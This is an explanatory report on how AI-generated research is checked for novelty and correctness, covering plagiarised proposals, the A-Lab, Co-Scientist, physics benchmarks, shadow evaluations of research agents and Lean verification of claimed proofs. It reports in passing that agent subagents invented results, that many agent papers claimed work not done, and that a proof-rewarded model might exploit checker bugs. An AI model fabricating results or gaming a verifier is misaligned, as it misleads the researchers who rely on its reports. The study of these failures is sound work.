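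### Looking for the source of a research proposal

Old work is harder to recognise in a research proposal than in a theorem, because a proposal can describe an existing method in new words. In a 2024 study by Chenglei Si and others, experts rated AI-written proposals as more novel than human ones, but nobody had told them to look for a source. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 researchers in language processing to assume plagiarism and search for it.

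The experts examined 50 documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 36 of them with the software from Si's study, on topics the experts had named as their specialities. The other 14 were showcase examples developers had published, four from Si's study and ten from an automated system called the AI Scientist. The experts scored each document from 1 to 5, where 1 meant completely original, 4 meant that much of the method combined two or three earlier works without credit, and 5 meant that the method matched one or two earlier papers part by part. Gupta and Pruthi then emailed the earlier papers' authors and asked them to confirm every score of 4 or 5.

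Those authors confirmed 12 of the 50 cases, or 24 percent. Another six had high scores but the authors could not be reached, and counting them raises the figure to 36 percent. The showcase examples did worse than the fresh proposals (5 of 14 confirmed, compared with 7 of 36), even though the developers had chosen them to represent their systems.

One of Si's examples proposed measuring a language model's uncertainty with a "resonance graph". An expert matched the proposal step by step with a 2023 paper, and *Generating with Confidence* calls the same object a weighted adjacency matrix. Its authors agreed with the match. The reviewers in Si's study had not noticed the overlap, probably because they were judging whether the idea seemed new and feasible.

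Telling experts to assume plagiarism can also lead them to report false matches. In four cases, researchers whose work had supposedly been copied lowered the expert's score by two points or more, which is a good reason to rely on the confirmed figure. But the experts had limited time and may also have missed some sources. Gupta and Pruthi did not check human-written proposals in the same way, so the study doesn't show that AI borrows more than people do. It also doesn't establish how the borrowing happened, because the software fetches related papers before it writes and the model may have seen others in training. Either way, a close match shows that the method isn't new.

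The software had its own novelty check, which searched an academic database and compared each proposal with the ten most similar papers. The check discarded only about 1 percent of proposals. To measure how well such checks work, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise the methods of 480 real papers as new proposals. This test gives an estimate of *r*, which is normally unknown. When the researchers supplied the original paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each recognised about 89 percent of the copies. When the models had to find the original through the database, they caught only 51 and 69 percent, respectively.

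The weak point was therefore finding the right paper, not recognising it. With *r* at 0.51, a search that finds nothing raises the probability of novelty only from 0.5 to 0.67. When *r* is near zero, an empty result barely changes that probability. OpenScholar and Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, caught none of the 36 copies they were tested on. Each copy came from a single paper, so proposals that blend several sources are probably harder to catch.

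### Known compounds under a new description

In materials science, checking whether a result is new may mean searching for a compound. In late 2023 the team behind the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, reported that it had made 41 new inorganic compounds in 17 days. Computer calculations had predicted the compounds, robots had mixed and heated the ingredients, and software had identified the products from their X-ray diffraction patterns, which depend on how the atoms are arranged.

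Robert Palgrave of University College London and other specialists compared those products with compounds already on record. *Google's latest AI upgrade gives scientists superpowers* (Griffin, 2025) notes that Palgrave's 2024 analysis concluded that none of the materials was new. The critics argued that many of the predictions put different metals in separate, regular positions, while the robots had more likely made known compounds in which the same metals share those positions at random. The two can have very similar patterns. The A-Lab's software had tested whether each product fitted the predicted structure, but establishing novelty also requires checking whether a known compound would fit equally well.

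Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team, replied that the work was meant to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and accepted that a human specialist could analyse the patterns better. His reply was more about the automation than about whether the compounds were new.

### A hypothesis already in print, in pieces

The dispute over Google's Co-Scientist is about how much of an answer can already be public before it stops counting as new. José Penadés and Tiago Costa of Imperial College London study cf-PICIs, stretches of bacterial DNA that spread by imitating phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a shell that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium. Cf-PICIs make their own shells but not their own tails. The researchers had spent years working out how identical cf-PICIs got into very different species. He, Patkowski and colleagues (2025) later reported in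 *Cell* that cf-PICIs take tails from the phages of unrelated species, which lets them enter new hosts.

Before publication, the team put the question to Co-Scientist. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*, it returned five ranked explanations within two days, and the top one matched the team's result. The team had kept its findings private because of a pending patent (Horizons, *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses*, 2025), so the system could not have read them. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes the proposal as independent.

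But the same laboratory had published a paper in 2023 showing that cf-PICIs steal phage tails to spread, and the researchers had given that paper to Co-Scientist. *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?*, a New Scientist article, pointed this out. Nobody needed a clever search to find the earlier work, since it was the researchers' own. Early reports of the match covered whether the answer was public, but not how much of it was.

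Only one step remained for Co-Scientist to contribute. In 2023 the researchers thought that cf-PICIs could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell, but they later discovered that cf-PICIs can also pick up tails floating outside cells. New Scientist suggests that the system may have succeeded because it overlooked the apparent limit that had held the researchers back. Penadés accepts that "everything was already published, but in different bits."

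Scientists have long counted such combinations as discoveries. King gives the example of Don Swanson, who in 1986 connected separate research on fish oil, blood viscosity and Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, when no publication had directly linked fish oil to the syndrome. By that standard, Co-Scientist's hypothesis was new, though it was a smaller advance than the phrase "years of work in two days" implies. It was not trivial, since Penadés's team tried other AI systems and none found the answer. Some failed even when the team gave them the paper that described it.

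The study reports one success on one question, and Maria Liakata, a specialist in language processing at Queen Mary University of London, told Horizons that it was more of a showcase. A better test of how much Co-Scientist adds to what it reads would be to run it again without the 2023 paper, and on several other questions whose answers only the laboratory knew.

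## Can experts test a system on results they have not yet published?

José Penadés and colleagues could test Co-Scientist because they had an answer that nobody outside their laboratory had seen. A system can't look up an unpublished result and is unlikely to have been trained on it, so an evaluator can use it as a reference answer. The researcher who has just done the work is also well informed enough to grade the system's response. Edison used the same approach when it compared Kosmos's analysis of cooled mice with another team's unpublished findings.

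An unpublished result may not be fully private. Most of Co-Scientist's hypothesis was already in print, and experts who use AI tools to work out their results may expose them to a model's developer. How much the test can show also depends on the question. In 2026, two groups tried it on very different kinds of question: physics calculations with a single answer, and open questions in AI research.

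### Fifty unpublished calculations

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists across theoretical physics for problems related to current research. Each problem needed an answer that was easy to check, hard to guess and not available anywhere. Some contributors used results from their notes that they had never bothered to publish. More often, contributors changed the parameters of a calculation from one of their recent papers. The organisers did not seek important open problems, because they wanted contributors to publish those directly. A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, but a physicist from a neighbouring specialty would need much longer.

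In one problem, the solver has to compute a single number, the Page time of a black hole in four-dimensional spacetime, which is the moment when the entropy of the black hole's radiation stops rising. An earlier paper worked out a similar case in five dimensions. The solver has to find that paper, adapt its equations, and solve them numerically, taking care at the end points, where the equations become singular. One of the earlier paper's authors needed about a day to solve the problem.

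Physicists often give such answers as formulas, which can be written in many equivalent forms. Chandra and colleagues therefore supplied values for the quantities involved and asked for the resulting number, so they did not need an LLM judge. In October 2026 or shortly before, they tested five agents, once with web search and once without. The agents could run code both times.

| Model | Correct with web search (of 50) | Correct without web search (of 50) |
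|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

With web search, GPT-6 Astra cost about $2.33 per problem. Each agent made only one full run in each condition, so small differences may be due to chance. For Astra's score of 49 out of 50, the Wilson formula from the Kosmos audit gives a 95 percent interval of about 90 to 99.6 percent. Astra's lead of three problems over Opus is not strong evidence that it is better. The problems are also not fully independent. GLM did worse with web search mainly because it carried an early sign error through a set of linked problems.

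Most of the agents did almost as well without web search, even though some problems require detailed formulas that the question didn't supply. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. The new answers could be reached with known methods, so the test measures how accurately an agent can adapt them. That is a large part of a physicist's work, and the team writes that some models may already do it better than the best human researchers.

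Changing the parameters of a published problem also exposes agents that copy too closely. On the Page-time problem, Gemini and GLM used the five-dimensional formulas without adapting them to four dimensions. In a problem about particles in a swirling fluid, Opus took the starting conditions from a related paper instead of the question. It did not make that mistake when it had no web search.

### When the expert's answer is wrong

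Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they consulted the experts who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. Once the experts fixed these errors, Astra's answer proved correct in every case.

Astra's one remaining failure was a problem that no agent solved. Agents had to work backwards from a picture of a curve to the differential equation that produced it, whereas the person who set the problem had started from the equation. The team concedes that the solution also involves some play on the wording of the question.

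A reference answer is one expert's claim, and if the result is unpublished, perhaps nobody else has checked it. Reviewers and readers often miss errors in published work, but they have a chance to find them. Keeping an answer private protects the test from leaks but also prevents reviewers and readers from catching errors in the answer.

As with Humanity's Last Exam, a wrong reference answer lowers the score of a system that answered correctly. Evaluators can fix this by rechecking answers that differ from the reference, but they have little reason to recheck answers that match it, so a system gets credit when it makes the same mistake as the expert. Rechecking only the disagreements can raise a system's score but never lower it. Shared mistakes are probably rare when the answer is a long number, unless both solutions rely on the same faulty paper. Evaluators could estimate how common they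 are by having a second expert solve a random sample of the problems on which the first expert and the system agreed.

Ansari and colleagues examined CritPt, a set of 70 research-level physics challenges, without access to the official answers, which are secret. Their specialists reviewed 56 of the challenges and derived their own solutions. They found 21 faulty, repaired 19 and dropped two. One of the faulty challenges, on the energy of a quantum magnet, did not specify which of two common conventions to use, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four.

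GPT-5.6 Sol's reported score was 32.3 percent on all 70 challenges, but it scored 87.5 percent on the 54 that the specialists kept. The repairs don't account for most of the increase, because the model already scored 82.6 percent on the 56 original questions when Ansari and colleagues graded it against their own solutions. They attribute most of the gap to differences in evaluation, and had seen grading software for other benchmarks reject correct answers written in a different form. However, outsiders can't rule out wrong official answers, because those answers are secret and the benchmark reports only total scores.

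For a different benchmark, Ansari and colleagues had the official solutions but asked reviewers to outline their own approach before reading them. This precaution also makes sense for unpublished answers, because an expert who reads a solution first may repeat any mistake in it.

### Open questions graded by the original authors

Since a research paper can't be checked against a single number, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, ran shadow evaluations on two unpublished submissions to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference. The researchers who wrote each paper graded an agent's attempt at its main question, because they had spent months on that question, while conference reviewers have little time and often disagree.

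The first paper, on "personas", is about whether researchers can measure and control a chatbot's personality traits by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The agent had to develop a method, find out whether it could change each trait separately, and test whether the traits affected a behaviour it had not trained directly.

The second concerns TabPFN, a model that classifies the rows of a table after seeing some labelled examples, without further training. Its accuracy can fall without warning when new data differ from the examples. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls but not when the data change without reducing accuracy. The alarm also had to use a property specific to this type of model.

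The authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches. Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, software that lets a model use tools and delegate work to subagents. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model credits, further credits for computing and full access to the web. Each could also ask for reviews of its drafts from a subagent that saw only the finished paper, and from three outside AI reviewing tools.

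The team intervened three times. It patched a software fault, asked for a more readable rewrite, and added the sixth day after both agents had submitted drafts that their own reviewer rated a "Weak Reject". The authors then graded the final papers on a conference review form.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
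| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 (reject) | 1/6 (strong reject) |
| Grader's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who reviewed the personas paper, objected that the agent seemed to have picked its five main traits by hand. The agent had also measured them mainly by counting words typical of each trait. A model trained on cheerful text will use cheerful words, so this measure could exaggerate how well the method controls personality. Africa also found the writing so dense and hedged that it was often hard to tell what the agent had done.

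Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto reviewed the TabPFN paper. The agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they did not work, and concluded that no internal signal could work. Nguyen called this "a huge leap". The paper also proposed an alarm that used only the model's predictions, but Nguyen recognised it as either a copy of one earlier method or part of another, depending on which of two conflicting descriptions was right.

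The reviews also show that having worked on the question helps a grader judge the results. Nguyen could confirm from experience that the internal signals the agent had tried do not work, so that part of the negative result was sound. Africa singled out one result as significant, though only because it was unexpected: a model trained to imitate the style of harmful answers did not go on to give very harmful ones.

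### What the agents could and could not do

The literature reviews impressed both graders, as did the agents' use of hundreds of hours of computing on real experiments. The agents repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset complete papers, although nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they could not fix. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case before the final draft. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their results look better.

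After reading the agents' logs, the team identified five weaknesses. The most basic was poor judgement about what publishable research requires. The agents' first ideas resembled the team's early approaches, but the agents tested these ideas on small, hand-made or artificial datasets and abandoned the ideas when the results were weak. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5 hours.

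The agents also did not respond creatively to criticism. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, their own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the points that the human graders later made. The agents mostly narrowed their claims and added caveats, although they needed to redesign the experiments.

The agents rarely started over. The TabPFN agent ruled out six approaches in its first 14 hours and never fundamentally changed direction, although it had more than 100 hours left. It wrote a paper arguing that the alarm it had been asked to build was impossible. The instructions may have contributed to this, because they required a paper and gave the agent no way to report failure.

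The agents also managed their resources badly. Neither spent much more than 40 percent of its model credits, though both could check their spending at any time. One declared its work complete seven hours before the deadline, soon after its own reviewer had rejected the work again.

The fifth weakness was that the agents gradually stopped following instructions. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. Each agent also had a credit for a paid reviewing tool and instructions to use it, but only one used it.

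Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's software for running agents. The agent again ran experiments that were too small, made no new contribution and submitted a badly formatted draft. It mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It did better in finding and using a dataset with a real data shift, while the earlier agents had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts. The team reports no score from the original authors for this paper, so the comparison is based on the team's own reading.

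### Objections to the shadow evaluations

Two papers are a very small sample. Before the experiment, 12 collaborators estimated the chance that an agent would produce a paper worth at least a weak accept, and their median answer was 30 percent. If that estimate were right and the two attempts were independent, both would fail 49 percent of the time, so the rejections are compatible with a system that succeeds fairly often. The reviews and logs are stronger evidence because they show the same mistakes on two unrelated questions.

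The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred approaches, both of which could have affected their grading. Africa, for example, complained in one comment that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", but marked the comment as something to leave out of a real review. The graders were also co-authors of the study, and some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace.

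Kirgis and colleagues reply that the papers were unambiguously poor. The agents' own reviewer also criticised the hand-picked traits, although it had no information about the researchers' approach. This is limited evidence, because the reviewer was given only weak papers and might have rejected good ones too. Faults such as the excess length, or the personas paper's lack of charts, don't depend on anyone's preferred approach.

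The team also invites other experts to judge the agents' work, but it could release only the personas paper and its logs because the human TabPFN paper was not yet public. Kapoor and Narayanan, two of the study's leaders, write in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) that they would like to include researchers who disagree with them in the core team for future evaluations.

Another objection is that the software around the model caused the failures. A fault in OpenClaw made the agent lose its accumulated context 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the personas run. Kirgis and colleagues argue that this mattered little because the two papers were similarly poor, but both were near the bottom of the scale, so any effect would have been hard to see. 虎嗅网's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a news story from *Nature*, reports an outside expert's view that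 tighter controls on the agent would have solved some of the problems.

The team's best reply is the repeat in Codex, where a different model in different software made similar mistakes. But the team ran this test only once, on one of the two questions, and had spent less time adapting Codex to the task. The team plans to test more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, and to keep improving the software.

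Kirgis and colleagues also describe a concurrent study by Ahmed and others, *Real science is harder than benchmarks* (2026), in which specialised AI systems produced full papers in the natural sciences and domain experts compared them with published originals by other researchers. Such graders have no approach of their own to defend, but they know less about the question than the original researchers do. A published original may also have been in a model's training data, a problem that shadow evaluations are designed to avoid.

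### Defined calculations and open questions

The two studies' results are not directly comparable, because the gap between 98 percent and a score of 1 out of 6 reflects differences in both tasks and models. Chandra and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The shadow evaluations were complete by early August and used older models.

In Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 87.5 percent on the repaired CritPt questions but produced no new contribution on the TabPFN question. Both results come from the same model, so the model's age can't explain the difference, though the different fields and forms of grading could.

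The main difference is that a defined calculation has one checkable answer. The Page-time problem specifies the black hole, the quantity and the units, so a poor choice of method usually produces the wrong number. For the TabPFN question, the agent first had to decide what would count as an answer, including which datasets were realistic, which existing alarms it had to beat, and how many failed attempts would justify a negative conclusion. Most of the graders' criticisms concerned those decisions.

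Chandra and colleagues similarly argue that in their own field, physics, someone must build a theory, choose a worthwhile question and turn it into a calculation before there is an answer to check. The experts who contributed the 50 problems had already done that work. In the team's experience, current agents are poor at switching to a simpler but equally interesting problem when the original proves too hard, though the team can't quantify this. Ansari and colleagues also ran GPT-based agents on several open problems in theoretical physics and had not fully solved any of them by September 2026.

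Some of the difficulty remains even when an agent is told what would count as an answer. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to their own papers. One of the 15 proposals was to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. The scientists also set the conditions a successful paper had to meet, which the agents could read before they started.

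Each of nine agents wrote one paper for each proposal, and none of the 135 papers met every condition. Of these, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they reported work the agent had not done or numbers that contradicted its records. GPT-6 Astra passed this check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. None of the other six agents' papers passed.

A paper failed if it missed a single condition, so a failed paper could still have some value. The grader, GPT-6 Astra, was also one of the nine models being compared. The results show that a model can get 49 of 50 calculations right and still fail to complete a research project to a scientist's specification.

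Part of the reason may be that a project has many more steps that can go wrong. If an agent gets each of 20 steps right 98 percent of the time, it will complete all 20 without an error only about 67 percent of the time, assuming the errors are independent and the agent doesn't catch them.

Claude Opus 4.8 was among the six models that never passed Lee's integrity check, which seems to conflict with Kirgis and colleagues' finding that it did not misrepresent its experiments. But Kirgis and colleagues looked for attempts to make results seem better than they were, while Lee's check also failed papers for mismatches with their code or records, which can come from carelessness. The main agent in the shadow evaluations also had explicit instructions to double-check its subagents' work.

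Africa and Nguyen could compare the agents' papers with research they had already done. The scientists in Lee's study had no such results. They could say what a good follow-up would have to establish, but they did not know what its results would be.

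## What settles a claim whose answer nobody knows?

A claim at the frontier has no known answer to check it against, so scientists need a test whose outcome doesn't depend on what anyone already believes. King draws the main distinction, which is that mathematicians establish a claim by proof, while empirical scientists need an experiment. The table compares five tests that scientists use in practice and gives their approximate costs.

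| Test | What it can settle | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Whether a mathematical statement follows from the axioms | Minutes to days of computing, once the proof exists | A formal statement that differs from the intended one |
| Rerunning code | Whether the program gives the reported numbers | Usually low, if the code and data are available | Mistakes in the code, the data or the choice of method |
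| Reanalysing data | Whether a separate analysis of the same measurements agrees | Days or weeks of a specialist's time | Faulty or scarce measurements |
| New experiment | Whether a prediction holds in nature | Weeks to years, plus materials | Flaws in the design, and rival explanations that predict the same outcome |
| Specialist committee | Whether the result means what its authors claim, and who deserves credit | Weeks of several experts' time | Errors that every member overlooks |

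The Kosmos audit shows that the choice of test affects which errors a scientist can find. Rerunning the code would have reproduced Kosmos's false correlation in the mouse data, but a scientist exposed it with a separate analysis. If the laboratory had mislabelled the mice before measuring them, that analysis would also have been wrong, and only new measurements could have exposed the mistake.

### How mathematicians checked the Riemann hypothesis

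The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that every other zero is a complex number whose real part is exactly 1/2, so they would all lie on one vertical line on a graph. If true, it would put the tightest possible limit on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) notes that people announce proofs every year and that almost all are wrong.

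On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. He published about 17 million lines of Lean and no paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which made ordinary refereeing impossible. But a computer can check a formal proof, which *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines as a proof checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

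Eight days earlier, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any Lean proof, particularly one written by an AI. Does the formal statement match the intended theorem? Does the code compile? Does it prove that statement? Is the proof valid, rather than exploiting a fault in Lean? On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered yes to all four.

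People have to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, because code can compile and still state the wrong one. Buzzard gives two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem. They state that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

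Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that mathematicians trusted and that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reported a formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year before the proof, so nobody tailored the wording to Alpöge's argument.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) gives the exact Lean definition of the hypothesis. In words, if the zeta function is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor a number of the form −2(*n* + 1) for a natural number *n*, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The formula has *n* + 1 because Lean's natural numbers start at zero. The definition excludes 1 because the zeta function has no finite value there, although Lean has to assign a value.

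Dozens of people then compiled the library and got identical copies of the raw proof. A library can give a familiar name a new meaning, for example by altering the definition of the zeta function, so the proof might still have proved the wrong statement. To check this, the community wrote the intended statement in a separate file that relied only on Mathlib, and two independent programs found that it exactly matched Alpöge's theorem. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, also confirmed that all 8,322 Mathlib files were byte-for-byte copies of the official ones.

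A dishonest author could also assume the conclusion. Lean accepts any statement declared as an axiom, so a file that declared the Riemann hypothesis an axiom would still compile. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes a check he ran at the University of Waterloo, which included a scan of all 175,187 files for unproved assumptions. The check found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

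That leaves faults in Lean itself. King remarks that nature is honest, meaning that the physical world doesn't try to deceive an experimenter. People using a proof checker have no such assurance, because a model rewarded for accepted proofs may find a bug and exploit it. Lean has had at least one bug of the kind that could let a false proof through.

The community therefore ran several checkers, which different people had written in different programming languages, so a bug in one was unlikely to affect the rest. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, provided standard set theory is sound. The checkers read an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered.

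A few checks stopped before reaching a verdict. In Sutherland's tests, five files exceeded one checker's default limit on the number of steps and passed when he raised the limit. Older versions of con-leche and con-ron declined the proof because they did not support one type of object in it, and a newer con-leche accepted it. The checkers had not found a faulty step in either case, so these results were not rejections.

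Rubinstein and Sutherland both ran their checks with Claude Code, so a version of the AI that helped find the proof also helped test it. Rubinstein published his scripts, Sutherland published his logs and the exported proof, and many others reproduced the result. The use of Claude would have been a serious weakness if its report were the only evidence of the outcome.

### What the check cost and what it left out

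Checking the finished proof was fast. One independent checker took about 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche took just over three minutes on 64. But repeating the comparison takes about 100 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary laptop has. Buzzard's own machine ran out of memory on Anthropic's 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He could compile the code only after Anthropic lent him a larger machine, which makes his check less independent than it looks.

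A proof achieves much more than testing the hypothesis case by case. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, quotes the announcement of a project that formally checked the zeros up to a height of 100 million, which took more than 240,000 processor-hours on a supercomputer. The check would have missed an exception just above that height. Con-leche took about 3.5 processor-hours to confirm a proof that covers every zero, although this figure excludes the work of finding and compiling the proof.

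None of these programs explains why the hypothesis is true. Rubinstein has begun a guide for human readers, which had reached 265 pages two days after the announcement. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. It also passed Rubinstein's checks, but code of that length is still hard to learn from.

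Some mathematicians want that understanding before they say they know the result. Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montreal, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes theorems checked in Lean, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". He was discussing OpenAI's October results, before Alpöge's announcement. That fairly describes what one person knows, but a reader who accepts a journal's verdict also relies on authority, usually that of a few referees whose work nobody can rerun.

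Torres reports that on the same day, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, which a human had written the older way, in ordinary mathematical prose. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it. Readers of such a draft have to argue over whether a reported gap is real and whether the author can repair it, while a Lean proof with a gap doesn't compile.

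### When nobody has agreed on the statement

The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually easy case because its statement takes one line once Mathlib has defined the zeta function. In an attempt Buzzard describes, stating the Hodge conjecture took more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. An error in any essential definition could change what the statement means.

Sometimes a proof is itself evidence that its definitions are right. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the rarest groups carefully, and he considers the proof's existence the strongest evidence that they are right. His reasoning is presumably that a wrong list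 would have made the theorem false, and so impossible to prove. The proof doesn't rule out a statement that is too weak, because a weaker statement is easier to prove.

A Lean file can also be correct and prove something other than the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard found that in about 38 of the 290, the code does not even state the main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume that a computer had checked the proof of the conjecture.

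Quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, posed the same difficulty on a larger scale. Physicists have used the theory for decades, but nobody had proved that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. In autumn 2026 OpenAI brought an AI-generated proof to five outside experts in mathematics and physics: Michael Douglas, David Gross, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. It came as a Lean proof and an informal version, which is 1,147 pages long according to *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026).

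The committee relied on a computer to check the logic and concentrated on meaning. In early November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements matched those standard in physics and mathematics, and comparing the Lean proof with the informal one.

On 25 November Douglas and colleagues reported that the check had found a problem: the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was at first "a bit too weak". It did not establish that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory, just as a proof that a shape has four equal sides doesn't establish that it is a square. The announcement could therefore have been unjustified even if every step of the Lean proof was valid. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them.

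For the Riemann hypothesis, independent experts had written the statement beforehand, so the prover had no influence over it. For Yang–Mills, OpenAI supplied both the proof and the first test of what it proved, so the committee's own tests were valuable. Those tests also required different expertise from the Lean checks, because only someone who knows the physics can judge what a theory must satisfy to count as Yang–Mills.

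The accepted proof covers only part of what OpenAI submitted. The *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* from KITP, the California physics institute where Gross works, describes a wider AI result about quantum chromodynamics (the full theory of the strong force) and completions of the Standard Model of particle physics. The committee released its remaining material on 25 November, marked as unassessed, with a note of the problems it already knew about.

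Mathematicians had pressed the committee to publish sooner. Douglas and colleagues defend a short, fixed delay because it lets readers see a proof together with an account of what it establishes. They concede that a group like theirs should not set such a policy for itself, and they have stopped withholding material pending a discussion among physicists. The Riemann proof is a good argument for immediate release, since dozens of volunteers checked it within a day, but they had a ready-made statement to compare it with. Anyone who downloaded the Yang–Mills proof on the first day could have run Lean successfully without noticing that the theorem was too weak.

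### Correct proofs with missing credit

The committee accepted OpenAI's proof but found that it did not properly credit the earlier work its construction builds on. A proof's validity does not depend on who had the idea, and the committee reviews the fairness of attribution separately from correctness. To assess attribution, a specialist has to recognise the main ideas in a proof, find where they came from, and check whether the author has cited those sources.

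An October 2026 test of AI on research mathematics measured how often correct solutions lacked adequate citations. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI systems on problems with known but short solutions, gave five systems ten problems and 24 hours. Thirty expert reviewers met for two days to grade the anonymised answers on correctness, exposition and attribution. GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems, but only four of its ten solutions had adequate citations, so at least three of the correct solutions lacked them. ProofCouncil, a system that an academic team built around Astra, solved nine and had adequate citations in seven.

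ProofCouncil's better result suggests that some citations are missing because systems search too little, which extra computing can partly correct. The improvement was expensive, since ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888 and Astra's cost $36. The ten problems already had human solutions, which may have made it easier for reviewers to judge which papers an answer should cite. Tracing where the ideas came from is much harder for a proof as long as OpenAI's 1,147 pages, and the people best able to do it are often those whose work is missing from the references.

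### A pattern in amniotic fluid

In biology, no program can decide whether an explanation is right. Keenan's *When AI co-scientists accelerate the pace of science* describes a University of Melbourne pilot in which three teams gave an AI system public data and a research goal. Lisa Hui, a professor of obstetrics, supplied her team's published measurements of proteins in amniotic fluid. The proteins came from extracellular vesicles, tiny membrane-bound packages that fetal tissues shed into the fluid. Hui's team wanted to know whether the AI could find signals they had missed.

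The proteins in the vesicles changed as pregnancy advanced. As its main finding, the AI proposed a sorting mechanism in which cells select different proteins for packaging at different gestational ages. The team found that this claim rested on a small number of samples and had limited statistical support. They also had a simpler explanation. The amount each tissue contributes to amniotic fluid changes as a fetus grows, so the mix of proteins changes even if no cell alters what it packs.

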